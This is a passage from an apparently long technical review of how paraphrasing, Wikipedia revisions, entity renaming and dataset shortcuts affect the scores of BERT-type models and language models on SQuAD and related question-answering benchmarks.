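| DistilBERT-base | 66.5 / 73.5 | 27.2 / 39.1 | 46.9% |
| SpanBERT-large | 77.8 / 84.7 | 32.9 / 42.6 | 49.7% |
| BERT-large | 75.3 / 81.7 | 32.9 / 40.7 | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 100 / 100 | 0 / 14.9 | 85.1% |

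RoBERTa-large's EM falls from 100 to 0 because the researchers chose only questions that it answered correctly before the paraphrase and incorrectly after it. They did not use the other five models to choose the questions, but those models resemble RoBERTa-large in design and were trained on the same SQuAD questions, so the questions it failed are probably harder than average for them too. The result shows that the models share weaknesses, since a paraphrase that misled one of them often misled the others, but it provides little evidence of how often a paraphrase misleads a model. The 158 questions are 1.5% of the development set, and ALBERT's loss on them would lower its F1 on the whole set by about 0.6 points.

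According to the paper, human performance remains high, but nobody measured it on the final 158 questions. People had checked only the earlier sample, where 69% of GPT-3.5's selections from the five languages were right. If the same rate holds for the final set, about 49 of its questions no longer have a clear answer or have a reasonable answer that is marked wrong. Those questions alone could account for up to 29 of the 38 F1 points ALBERT lost. The true rate may well be lower than 69%, because the researchers chose the five languages using the same sample.

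Some failures are hard to excuse, however. A passage describes an invention "by British engineer Arthur Woolf", and a question asks for Woolf's nationality. The paraphrase moves "British engineer Arthur Woolf" unchanged to the start of the sentence, and the predicted answer changes from "British" to "engineer".

Other cases are less clear. One passage says that a Harvard professor died in 1803 and that Harvard's president, Joseph Willard, "died a year later, in 1804". In the paraphrase, Willard still dies a year later, but "in 1804" now dates the struggle over the two men's successors. RoBERTa-large answers 1803 when asked for the year of Willard's death. The human annotator added one to 1803, but the original passage required no arithmetic.

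Wu and colleagues read 50 of the failures and found three likely causes. The paraphrase had changed key words in the sentence containing the answer, rearranged that sentence, or made some other sentence share more words with the question. They concluded that the models probably rely mostly on matching words between question and passage. The examples fit this explanation, but they are all failures. Without a count of how often the models still answered correctly after the same changes, it isn't clear how much each change matters.

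The Wikipedia study shows the effect of selection more clearly, because Wu and colleagues tested the same models on the same kind of edit with and without selection. For each pair of neighbouring versions of a passage, they treated the version that BERT-type models handled better as the original and the other as the altered version. They then kept only the questions on which at least one of these models failed, which left a challenge set of 234 questions for SQuAD 1.1. This selection removes most of the revisions that made a passage easier, so one would expect some drop in scores even if editors helped the models as often as they hurt them.

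The 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues also reports several language models' results on all the revised passages. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| Model | Change on all revised passages | Change on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | −0.3% | −11.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |
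| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa helped to select the challenge set, so their large drops on it are expected. The four other models had no part in selecting it, but they also lost between 9% and 16%. Passages that cause errors in a model of BERT's type are therefore harder for language models too. On an ordinary sample of revisions, however, the same language models lost almost nothing.

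OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score on the challenge set's revised passages, but it still fell from 93.2 to 85.9, a net loss of 17 questions out of 234. The chat-style models lost between 6.4% and 16.7% of their scores. On a second challenge set, made from SQuAD 2.0, they lost between 4.4% and 28.3%. The largest loss was Falcon 7B's, a drop of only 9 points, from 32.8 to 23.5, but from a very low starting score. Larger models did not always lose less. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, Qwen2.5 lost 7.8% with 7 billion parameters and 11.6% with 14 billion.

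All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. SQuAD has also been public since 2016, so the models may have seen its passages and answers during training, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. Memorized answers would raise scores on the original passages, which could exaggerate the drop on the revised ones.

Revisions seem to lower scores somewhat more on other datasets, even when the questions aren't selected because models failed them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the scores of eleven language models fell by between 3.1% and 5.3%. On DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic, the score of the smallest model (Llama 3.2 1B) fell by 10.0%, while two others rose by about 2%. Of the failed questions that people checked, they could answer 72% from BoolQ and 86% from DROP. Many of the BoolQ questions they missed were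 already unclear before revision, such as whether "you" need a visa to visit Oman.

### Retraining and worked examples

If models fail because they have seen too little variety in wording, paraphrased training passages should help. Wu and colleagues translated part of the SQuAD training set into Finnish and back into English, and added 8,075 questions about the new passages. On the 158 selected questions, SpanBERT improved the most, from an F1 of 42.6 to 48.3. BERT-large, ALBERT and DeBERTa gained between 1.6 and 2.9 points, and DistilBERT lost 2.9.

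The gains are small next to drops of about 40 points. The retrained models also did better on the original passages. BERT-large's score on those rose from 81.7 to 85.8, about a point more than its gain on the paraphrases. ALBERT and DeBERTa gained more on the paraphrases than on the originals, but by less than a point. The extra passages seem to have made most of the models a little better at SQuAD in general, with almost no additional benefit on reworded text.

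Retraining on Wikipedia revisions had a larger effect on the Wikipedia challenge set. With 22,033 additional questions about revised training passages, DeBERTa's drop shrank from 15.2% to 11.2% and DistilBERT's from 32.4% to 18.2%, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 12%. Selection probably explains some of this improvement too. The challenge set contains questions that the old models got wrong, partly by bad luck, and a newly trained model would tend to get some of them right even without new data. Comparing the retrained models with new models trained on the usual data would show how much the revisions contributed.

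For language models, Wu and colleagues tried putting two worked examples in the prompt, each with an original and a revised passage. Qwen2.5 3B's relative drop in score from original to revised passages grew from 13.0% to 22.4%. OLMo 7B, a model with openly available training data, did worse on both kinds of passage: its score fell from 90.2 to 76.5 on the originals and from 82.9 to 76.1 on the revised ones. Its relative drop still shrank, from 8.1% to 0.6%, because its score on the originals fell more.

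### A small test on science questions

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested rewording on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Unlike SQuAD, ARC has no passages, so a model has to know the answer. One language model reworded about 300 questions from the easy part of ARC and about 300 from the hard part, and another answered them. The answer options stayed the same.

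| Model answering | Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Hard | 75% | 69% |

These drops of 6 to 10 points are much larger than those from ordinary Wikipedia revisions, even though nobody picked out the questions that models failed. One likely reason is that rewording a question always changes text the model needs, while many Wikipedia revisions change a sentence unrelated to the answer.

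Faulty rewording is another possible reason. Navarro Carranza read some of the new questions and found that the models that reworded them had occasionally added or left out information, but gives no count. If a faulty question leaves Qwen guessing among four options, one faulty question in eleven is enough to produce its whole drop on the easy part. Wu, Arendt and Volkova found that sentence paraphrases changed the meaning of 17% of the passages they checked, so one in eleven is quite plausible.

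### One model, five results

BERT-large took part in all of the SQuAD studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model nearly the same. (The studies used slightly different versions of it. The first row of the table counts correct answers, and the others use F1.)

| Test on SQuAD 1.1 | Does the edit reach the answer's sentence? | Selected for failure? | Relative drop |
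|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the other sentences | No | No | 0.4% |
| Wikipedia revisions | Sometimes | No | 0.6% |
| Paraphrase of the whole passage | Nearly always | No | 6.7% |
| Wikipedia challenge set | Often | Yes | 16% |
| Back-translation, 158 questions | Nearly always | Yes | 50% |

Selection makes the biggest difference, raising the drop from 0.6% to 16% for Wikipedia revisions and from 6.7% to 50% for paraphrases, although the two sets of paraphrases came from different programs.

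Paraphrasing everything except the sentence containing the answer barely lowered BERT-large's score, but paraphrasing that sentence too lowered it by 6.7%. The amount of rewritten text can't explain the difference, because a typical passage has several sentences and the first test rewrote all but one. The two tests again used different paraphrasing programs, so some of the gap may come from the quality of the paraphrases.

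Scoring matters less here than in an answer-only test, because the gold answers still appear in the passages. It can still reject a correct answer when a paraphrase creates a new acceptable one. One passage says that corn production suffers from "sharp weather-related fluctuations", and the gold answers to a question about the cause of fluctuations include "weather-related" and "weather". The paraphrase replaces "sharp" with "severe". Two people answered "severe weather" and "severe weather-related", and both got an EM of 0, although Wu and colleagues accepted both answers when checking by hand.

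The Wikipedia study used looser scoring for language models. A manual check of 468 responses confirmed 99.8% of the "correct" verdicts from this scoring and 95.1% of the "wrong" ones. Errors of that size could explain very little of a drop of 8% or more.

The tests without selection are the better guide to how much rewording lowers scores. Scores for BERT-type models fell by at most 1% after ordinary revisions to a SQuAD 1.1 passage, and by 5% to 7% after a machine paraphrased the whole passage. People also failed on about half of the paraphrased questions they tried, so the part of this larger drop that reflects the models' reading is probably closer to 3%.

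## What happens when the answer keeps its role but gets another name?

Unlike rewording, renaming changes the answer, because the passage then describes a different person, company or place in the same role. A model should respond with the new name, but if it relies on the surrounding text, it should answer equally well with either name, since that text still makes clear who did what. Renaming only removes any help the model got from having seen the old name before.

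In the SQuAD passage about the Denver Broncos, the right answer is Demaryius Thomas, who has 105 receptions to Emmanuel Sanders's 76. A tester could replace Thomas's name throughout the passage with any of these invented examples.

| Source of the new name | New gold answer |
|---|---|
| Answers to other questions in the same test set | Richard Winfrey |
| A database of real names | Ashvith Keller |
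| Random letters, as many as in the original | Xqovrtlpe Wkdzuf |

A reader can answer the question without having heard of these players. A span-extraction model can no longer answer "Demaryius Thomas", because those words are no longer in the passage. If it now picks "Emmanuel Sanders", its earlier correct answer depended partly on Thomas's name. BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia may well have included text about Thomas as a Broncos player.

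### SQuAD and automatically labelled datasets

Yan and colleagues tested all three kinds of name. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a variant of BERT) on each of five datasets. In SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, people had marked the answers in the passages. SearchQA and TriviaQA use distant supervision, which automatically pairs a question whose answer is known with web text that contains the answer, and assumes that the text answers the question.

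The assumption can fail, for example when a quiz question asks for a British author and the web page mentions the answer, Jack Higgins, without giving his nationality or profession. A model can then get the training example right only by learning something about the name "Jack Higgins".

This table shows BERT's EM on the questions whose answers the program could rename.

| Names in the passage | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
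|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From the same test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

Replacing the answers' names with random letters lowered BERT's score by about two thirds on the automatically labelled datasets but by only 5% on SQuAD. Replacing them with real names from databases lowered it by 2.4 points on SQuAD and 23.0 on TriviaQA. Larger versions of the models were no more robust on TriviaQA.

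Yan and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers shared any word with the gold answer. On the original SQuAD passages, about a third did not, and the rest mostly had the wrong boundaries. With random letters, that share rose to 43%. Combining these figures with the EM scores shows that about 3.5 of the 4.3 lost points came from answers that had no word in common with the gold answer.

Replacing place names lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, substituting names from a database lowered BERT's score by 19.0 points when the answer was a person and by 36.3 when it was a place. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little variety in place names, because TriviaQA's training set has 54,000 names of people but only 12,000 of places.

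BERT's answers on SQuAD therefore depend little on particular names, but that doesn't mean it reads the passage. Renaming leaves the words around the answer in place, so the rule "choose the name closest to '105 receptions'" would find the right player under any of the names in the first table, as long as the model recognises the random letters as a name.

### Two more tests on SQuAD

Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020), in a paper on BERT also titled *What's in a Name?*, used a harsher method. For each text, they tried up to 50 random replacements of a name, then put the version on which the model did worst in a worst-case set and the version on which it did best in a best-case set.

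The gap between the sets can be large. In coreference resolution (working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing), BERT's F1 was 76.5 on the original texts, 60.9 on the worst-case set and 87.9 on the best-case set. Worst-case scores are much lower than a user would typically see. If only one name in a hundred changed a prediction, trying 50 names would still turn up one that did about 40% of the time.

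On SQuAD 1.0, however, the same method had almost no effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose questions that contain a person's name and tried ten replacements for each. BERT's F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9. They report only one score after the replacement, presumably the worst case.

The edited name is the one in the question, so the result is less relevant to answers than it looks. The answer may be an unchanged date or place. The researchers presumably changed the name in both the question and the passage, since otherwise the two would refer to different people. A model that finds the answer by matching the question's words to the passage would then do just as well with the new name.

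Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, changed names in much more of the text. They noticed that about 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 are in Europe or the Americas. For their test set, AfriSQuAD2, they replaced the names of people, organisations, nationalities and three kinds of place with African ones from Wikidata, in the passages, questions, answers and titles. EM fell from 88.1 to 84.1 for DeBERTa-large, from 85.1 to 81.6 for RoBERTa-large and from 80.8 to 79.3 for BERT-large.

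BERT seems the most robust of the three, but its total hides two opposite changes.

| Questions | BERT-large, original names | BERT-large, African names | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 79.4 | 71.5 | −7.9 |
| Unanswerable | 82.3 | 87.1 | +4.8 |
| All | 80.8 | 79.3 | −1.5 |

A model would produce this pattern simply by abstaining more often. Siro and Ajayi read a sample of questions and found many answerable ones on which BERT had abstained, mostly where the question or answer contained a new name. BERT therefore lost some of the 7.9 points because it was less confident and abstained, which a SQuAD 1.1 model can't do.

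Some of the drop also comes from the edits. In Siro and Ajayi's example, the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. After the renaming, the Aremu give their name to Nairobi, in Nigeria. The two names no longer resemble each other, and Nairobi is in Kenya, not Nigeria. Siro and Ajayi caution that faulty edits may explain part of the drop.

### Known facts, pieces of names and types of answer

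A new name can cause errors for at least three reasons. The model may have relied on facts about the old entity. It may handle the new name badly because it splits rare words into pieces. Or it may fail to identify the new name as the type of thing the question asks for.

Replacement names from the same test set are the best check on the first cause. They are as ordinary as the original names, but what a model has learned about whoever or whatever they name no longer fits the passage. With these names, BERT lost 14.4 points on TriviaQA and 2.5 on SQuAD. Faulty edits could explain much of the SQuAD drop. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA passages with people's names and found that their program had missed a mention of the old name in four. If a span-extraction model returns a leftover old name, the scorer counts it as wrong.

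The evidence for the second cause is mostly anecdotal. BERT splits "Tobey" into "To" and "bey", and "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", so each name begins with what looks like a preposition. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a BERT model for correcting grammar deleted "Injuin" from a sentence, perhaps because no "in" belonged there. But the number of pieces in a name made no significant difference to that model's accuracy.

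Unfamiliar words do little harm on SQuAD either. About a third of the words in the original answer names never occur in the answer names of the training set. When the replacement names come from a database, the share rises to 94%, yet BERT scores 78.8, compared with 78.7 for names from the test set.

The third cause probably matters more when a name stops looking like a name. Yan and colleagues trained a separate program on SQuAD's passages to recognise people, organisations and places. It recognised 84% of the original place names that served as answers, but only 43% of the replacements from the database and 28% of the random strings. For people, its accuracy fell from 76% to 58% with database names and 60% with random letters. This program did not answer questions, so its results show only that the new names are harder to classify, but place names were also the hardest for BERT.

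Comparing RoBERTa and SpanBERT helps to separate the first cause from the other two. Both models learn by filling in hidden words, but SpanBERT's training hides stretches of several words at once, and the model must also predict them from the words at their edges. The table gives EM on TriviaQA.

| Names in the passage | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| From the same test set | 67.8 | 68.3 |
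| From databases | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Random letters | 35.6 | 51.9 |

Both models lose 10.8 points when the new names are familiar. SpanBERT does better only as the names get stranger. Its training seems to help it treat an unknown string as a unit that can be an answer, but not to reduce its reliance on known facts. This may be why Balasubramanian and colleagues, who used real names, found SpanBERT hardly more robust than BERT at coreference resolution and paraphrase detection.

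Yan and colleagues then trained SpanBERT further with entity masking, which hid a whole name in half of the cases. Its EM rose from 51.9 to 55.5 on TriviaQA with random letters, and from 57.9 to 59.3 on SearchQA with database names. Some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. On SQuAD, EM fell slightly with every kind of name, from 86.8 to 86.0 on the original passages and from 83.0 to 82.7 with random letters. Before this training, SpanBERT had lost only 3.8 points to random letters on SQuAD, so it had little to regain.

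### When the passage contradicts stored knowledge

A language model that writes its own answer can give the old name even when the passage no longer contains it, which a span-extraction model can't do. Longpre and colleagues measured how often this happens. In one of their examples, "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in the passage, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

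From the questions that the model had first answered correctly, they calculated

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

leaving out any third answer. The main model was T5, a Google model that writes its answers. After training on Natural Questions, its ratio was 29.5% on the training questions. On new questions it was 27.1% if the answer had occurred in training and 1.5% if it had not. Most of what it fell back on was therefore answers it had practised. The ratio rose with size, from under 15% to at least 50% on familiar answers as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

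For a RoBERTa model that selects spans, the ratio was close to zero. But at least 15% of the time, this model gave a third answer that was neither the old name nor the new one. On passages from NewsQA, a dataset of news articles, it did so 27% of the time. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these third answers. About a third were variants of the old or new name, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and the other 65% were unrelated spans. So on Natural Questions, the model chose the wrong part of the passage after roughly one renaming in ten. People also found the intended answer less often in the renamed passages than in the originals, by nine percentage points.

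T5's memorization ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained it on passages that a search program had ranked lower and that contained the answer less often. Training it on passages chosen by people, which always contained the answer, nearly eliminated memorization. This experiment supports Yan and colleagues' explanation for the difference between SQuAD and TriviaQA, because it changes the passages and keeps the questions the same. Every training question in SQuAD 1.1 has its answer in the passage, so training on it does little to encourage a model to answer from memory.

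Later work found that models gave the original name less often when they had good evidence. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many retrieved passages together. When the answer was renamed in all of them, the memorization ratio was between 2% and 15%.

Current language models almost always follow a simple text that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models 450 factual questions, each after a single sentence that gave a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a second test, the conversation included the model's own earlier answer before the false sentence. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five tested models were more likely to keep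 their answer if the fact was well known.

These sentences closely resembled the questions ("The director of this film is X", then "Who directed this film?"), so finding the answer took almost no reading. The experiment shows whether a model answers from the text or from its own knowledge, and instructions can reverse the result. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence only 6% to 71% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that conflicts between the two sources do little harm in tasks that need little knowledge and much more in tasks that need a lot, even with explicit instructions.

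### Made-up names and current models

When a passage contains a false sentence about a real person, a model may fail because it misreads the sentence or because it relies on stored knowledge instead. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) therefore recommends passages about imaginary people and facts, where stored knowledge can neither help nor mislead. GPT-4 and the other models tested still had trouble with such passages when the text described hypothetical situations.

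In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions about each introduction and made ten fictitious versions of it. A language model invented the names, and the researchers checked that nothing on Wikipedia or the web already had them. They also changed numbers and dates, under rules that kept each text coherent. For example, if a disaster had nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up to the stated total.

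One question per article resembles a SQuAD question, because its answer appears in the text and changes with the names and numbers. All nine tested models scored lower on the fictitious versions of these questions, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and for six of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. Scores on the original versions were high. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fell from 100% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99% to 96%, a difference that could be chance.

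Giving the real answer from memory accounted for at most 1% of each model's errors on these questions. Familiar names seem to help in some less direct way, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who is who in a dense text. Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the drop is larger for names that occur often in the training data, and found no clear relationship in the one model they checked.

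The main test changes names and values together, so it can't show how much the names matter on their own. A smaller test changed them separately for three models, using 400 questions whose answers stayed the same in every version. When only the names changed, OLMo-3 7B Instruct scored 3.8 points lower. The other two models dropped 1.3 and 1.7 points, which could be chance. One of them, Qwen3.5 35B, dropped 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed.

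Names can also matter when they are not the answer. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models recognize mock politeness in dialogues. The researchers renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions but kept their ranks, relationships and words. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, each lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points, averaged over two sets of new names. A model trained specifically for the task held its score.

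### One fact under two names

The largest effect of changing a name in recent work comes from a test without passages. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 language models about facts from Wikidata, once using an entity's usual name and once using another name for it. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ. When the question used his pseudonym Jack Back, the model answered "actor".

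In a preliminary test with 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 23.7% of pairs. Based on Nishida and colleagues' counts, the model got about 7,100 questions right with the usual name, but got about 2,800 of those wrong with the other name. About 600 answers changed from wrong to right. In the main experiment, all 13 models were inconsistent to some degree. Changes in spelling or punctuation hurt performance least, and abbreviations such as "NYT" for "The New York Times" were especially difficult.

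These are failures to recall a fact. They can't show that a model misreads a text, because the model had no passage to read, but they do complicate tests that include a passage. If a model has more trouble recalling what it knows about Saint Peter when he is called "Simon Peter", then putting that alias into a passage changes the wording and also makes that knowledge harder to use. A lower score could reflect this second effect rather than poor reading.

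## Which regularities in SQuAD can stand in for reading?

BERT's scores on SQuAD fell only slightly when the names in the answers were changed, so it must find most answers from the surrounding text. It can do this without much reading, because a question often repeats words from the sentence that answers it and usually shows what type of answer to look for. One sentence is nearly always enough to answer the question, and it is often the first in the passage. These regularities probably all come from how Stanford collected the questions.

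### Matching words and answer types

The crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph, so the two often share words. Even a worker who avoided the paragraph's wording would have to name the church when asking about a particular church. In the sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand, only a third of the questions replaced an important word with a synonym. Differences in grammar were more common (64%), but a rearranged sentence still contains the same words.

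The type of answer is also easy to guess. Most answers are names, numbers or short phrases, because workers highlighted the shortest possible answers. The question word narrows the type further, since "when" calls for a time and "who" for a person.

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, combined the two cues in one rule: choose a span of the expected type that is near words from the question. Their example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, then lists "Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)" as examples.

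1. "When" calls for a time, which leaves three candidates, the three pairs of years.
2. Only 1688–1692 comes directly after words from the question, so the rule selects it.

The rule has to favour the question words closest to the candidate answer, or those in front of it, rather than just count the ones nearby, because "St. Kazimierz Church" also comes shortly after 1677–1696. But applying it doesn't require connecting the church with the building activity mentioned earlier, or working out that the years in brackets are building dates.

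Weissenborn and colleagues tested how well a model can find answers by matching the expected answer type and nearby question words. They built a small neural network that largely ignores word order. For every span of up to ten words, it adds a score for answer type to a score for nearby question words. It reached an F1 of 56.2 on the development set, compared with 51.0 for Stanford's logistic regression.

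They also built a stronger model, FastQA, which processes the words in order. Its input includes a mark on each passage word that also occurs in the question and a second signal for words with similar meanings. FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, close to BiDAF's 77.3, although it lacks BiDAF's detailed comparison of question and passage. Adding only a yes-or-no mark for whether each word occurs in the question raised an early version's score from 58.2 to 71.8.

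Weissenborn and colleagues then read 50 of FastQA's correct answers and 55 of its errors. The simple rule could explain about 44 of the correct answers, but that doesn't prove FastQA used the rule, because a careful reader would give the same answers. The errors are better evidence, since applying the rule blindly could explain about 35 of them. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan government discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from "Tibetan Buddhism", instead of Taoism.

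Later models also do better when a question shares more words with its passage. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a separate BERT model on each of five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and tested every model on all five. More of the models correctly answered questions that had more of their words in the passage. But when a question was unanswerable, high overlap made the models more likely to give an answer when none existed.

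Answer type alone is a much weaker cue. Sen and Saffari tried a rule that returns the first person named in the passage, whatever the question. It got an F1 of 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0. Only about 13% of SQuAD's answers are people, and half of the development questions in version 2.0 have no answer, so a person is the right answer to about 6% of questions. Most of the score presumably comes from passages that name nobody, where the rule returns nothing and gets credit if the question is unanswerable.

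### One sentence is usually enough

Most questions ask about one fact, because workers who write five questions in four minutes have little time to connect distant parts of a paragraph, and each answer has to be a single short span. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, checked 50 development questions by hand. A reader needed one sentence to answer 45, two sentences for three, and more for one, and could not answer the last even from the whole passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that a higher share, 13.6%, involve several sentences, but they also counted questions where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

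Word matching usually finds the sentence that contains the answer. Min and colleagues ranked each passage's sentences by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. The sentence with the answer came first for 81.2% of the questions. A typical passage has about five sentences, so a random choice would be right about a fifth of the time.

DCN+, a strong model of the time, reached an F1 of 85.1 when trained and tested on only the sentence containing the answer, compared with 83.1 on whole passages. The other sentences therefore didn't help overall, and probably lowered the model's score a little.

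A model that has found the right sentence must still pick the answer from it. One sentence says that Denver's defense sacked the quarterback Cam Newton "seven times" and forced him into "three turnovers". When asked how many times the defense forced Newton into turnovers, DCN+ gave a wrong answer even though it was given only this sentence. The phrase "seven times" probably misled it, because it also contains a number and repeats the word "times" from the question.

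### Answers in the first sentence

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the answer is in the paragraph's first sentence for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. That is about a third, whereas an even spread over the sentences would give roughly a fifth. The workers who wrote the questions may have started at the top of the paragraph.

Ko and colleagues tested whether models can learn this pattern by training three of them on only those questions. They then compared the models' F1 on development questions whose answer is in the first sentence with their F1 on the rest.

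| Model | Training questions | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | First-sentence answers only | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| XLNet | First-sentence answers only | 87.2 | 16.8 |
| BERT | First-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| BERT | All | 88.7 | 88.6 |

When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions whose answers were in the passage's first sentence, it scored 37.5 on the whole development set. It scored 85.1 after training on equally many questions drawn at random, so the smaller number of training questions did not cause the low score. Shuffling the sentences in the first-sentence training passages alone raised the score from 37.5 to 81.9.

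Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, found the same with six BERT-type models. After training on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, the models averaged 91.1 on questions of that kind and 22.9 on the others. After training on a normal sample of the same size, they averaged 90.3 and 89.8.

Models therefore learn very easily to rely on position if it always works. But in the ordinary training data, looking only in the first sentence would fail on two out of three questions. BERT also does equally well when the answer comes later, so position can't explain its high score on SQuAD.

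### What BERT can do without

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) removed information that a reader would seem to need and measured how much of the score remained. They trained BERT-large on the normal SQuAD 1.1 data and altered only the development questions and passages, except in the test with anonymised vocabulary, where they also altered the training data.

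| What the model receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full question and passage | 91.5 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 |
| Random numbers instead of the real ones | 89.5 |
| Content words only | 80.7 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 |
| Anonymised vocabulary | 61.2 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 |
| Function words only | 17.4 |
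| Question words only ("who", "when") | 15.2 |
| No question | 12.0 |

The "content words only" test hides function words such as "the", "of" and "by" in the passage, which removes much of the grammar. BERT's score fell by 10.8 points, but by only 6.1 when Sugawara and colleagues also trained it on such passages. So the names, nouns and verbs are enough for most of the questions that BERT can answer.

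Keeping only the most similar sentence means keeping the one that shares the most words with the question. If the answer is in another sentence, no model can find it. The score is still 68.5 points, three quarters of the full score, so counting shared words must find the right sentence for most questions. This fits the result of Min and colleagues, who found the right sentence for 81.2% of questions with a slightly better way of counting.

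Anonymising the vocabulary removes the meaning of every word. Each word becomes a label with its part of speech and a number, and a word gets the same label in the question and the passage. In one example, the question is to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes. The answer, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", becomes nouns 27, 28 and 29, and BERT found all three. A model can still match nouns 7 and 8 ("Virgin Mary") across the two texts, and the same verb follows them in both.

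BERT kept two thirds of its full score on text anonymised to only 248 different symbols. Word meanings and facts about the world can't have contributed to that score, so it is the clearest sign of how far pattern matching can go on SQuAD. But the result required training on the anonymised text, and BERT may do something different with real words.

A question word alone, such as "who", indicates that the answer is a person but not which person. With only question words, BERT scores 15.2, about three points higher than with no question at all, so the answer type helps little without other words from the question to locate the answer. A model trained on such stripped questions would probably score somewhat higher, since BERT was not trained on them.

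For a model trained on normal sentences, word order matters more than these results might suggest. BERT lost 29 points when Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, even though they kept the answer intact. But after training on shuffled sentences, it scored 82.4. A model trained this way can therefore answer most SQuAD questions even when the words in each sentence are out of order.

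People can also answer many of these questions from damaged text. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly from the full text and checked whether a person could still justify an answer after the text was damaged. All 20 were solvable from the content words, 14 with anonymised vocabulary, 14 with shuffled sentences and eight with the whole passage shuffled. BERT's success rates on the sampled questions were similar. A high score on damaged text therefore shows that SQuAD's questions are undemanding, but doesn't show that BERT answers them in a way no person would.

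### Wrong labels and ignored question words

Sen and Saffari's other experiments used SQuAD 2.0, where a model can also abstain. Those results are harder to interpret, because a damaged question may make the model abstain more often.

Sen and Saffari's experiment with wrong training labels avoids this problem because they report its results only for answerable questions. They replaced some training answers with random spans of the same length from the same passage. F1 was 78.5 with clean training data, 77.1 with 10% of the answers replaced, 73.9 with 50% and 32.1 with 90%. A model trained on TriviaQA with 90% random answers scored 0. They conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivial to answer.

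A model could get this result by learning either a real skill or a shortcut from the correct examples. Even with 90% of the answers replaced, nearly 9,000 correct ones remain, and the random ones don't teach any consistent rule. SQuAD's passages are also much shorter than TriviaQA's (120 words on average against 746), so a model has fewer wrong spans to choose from.

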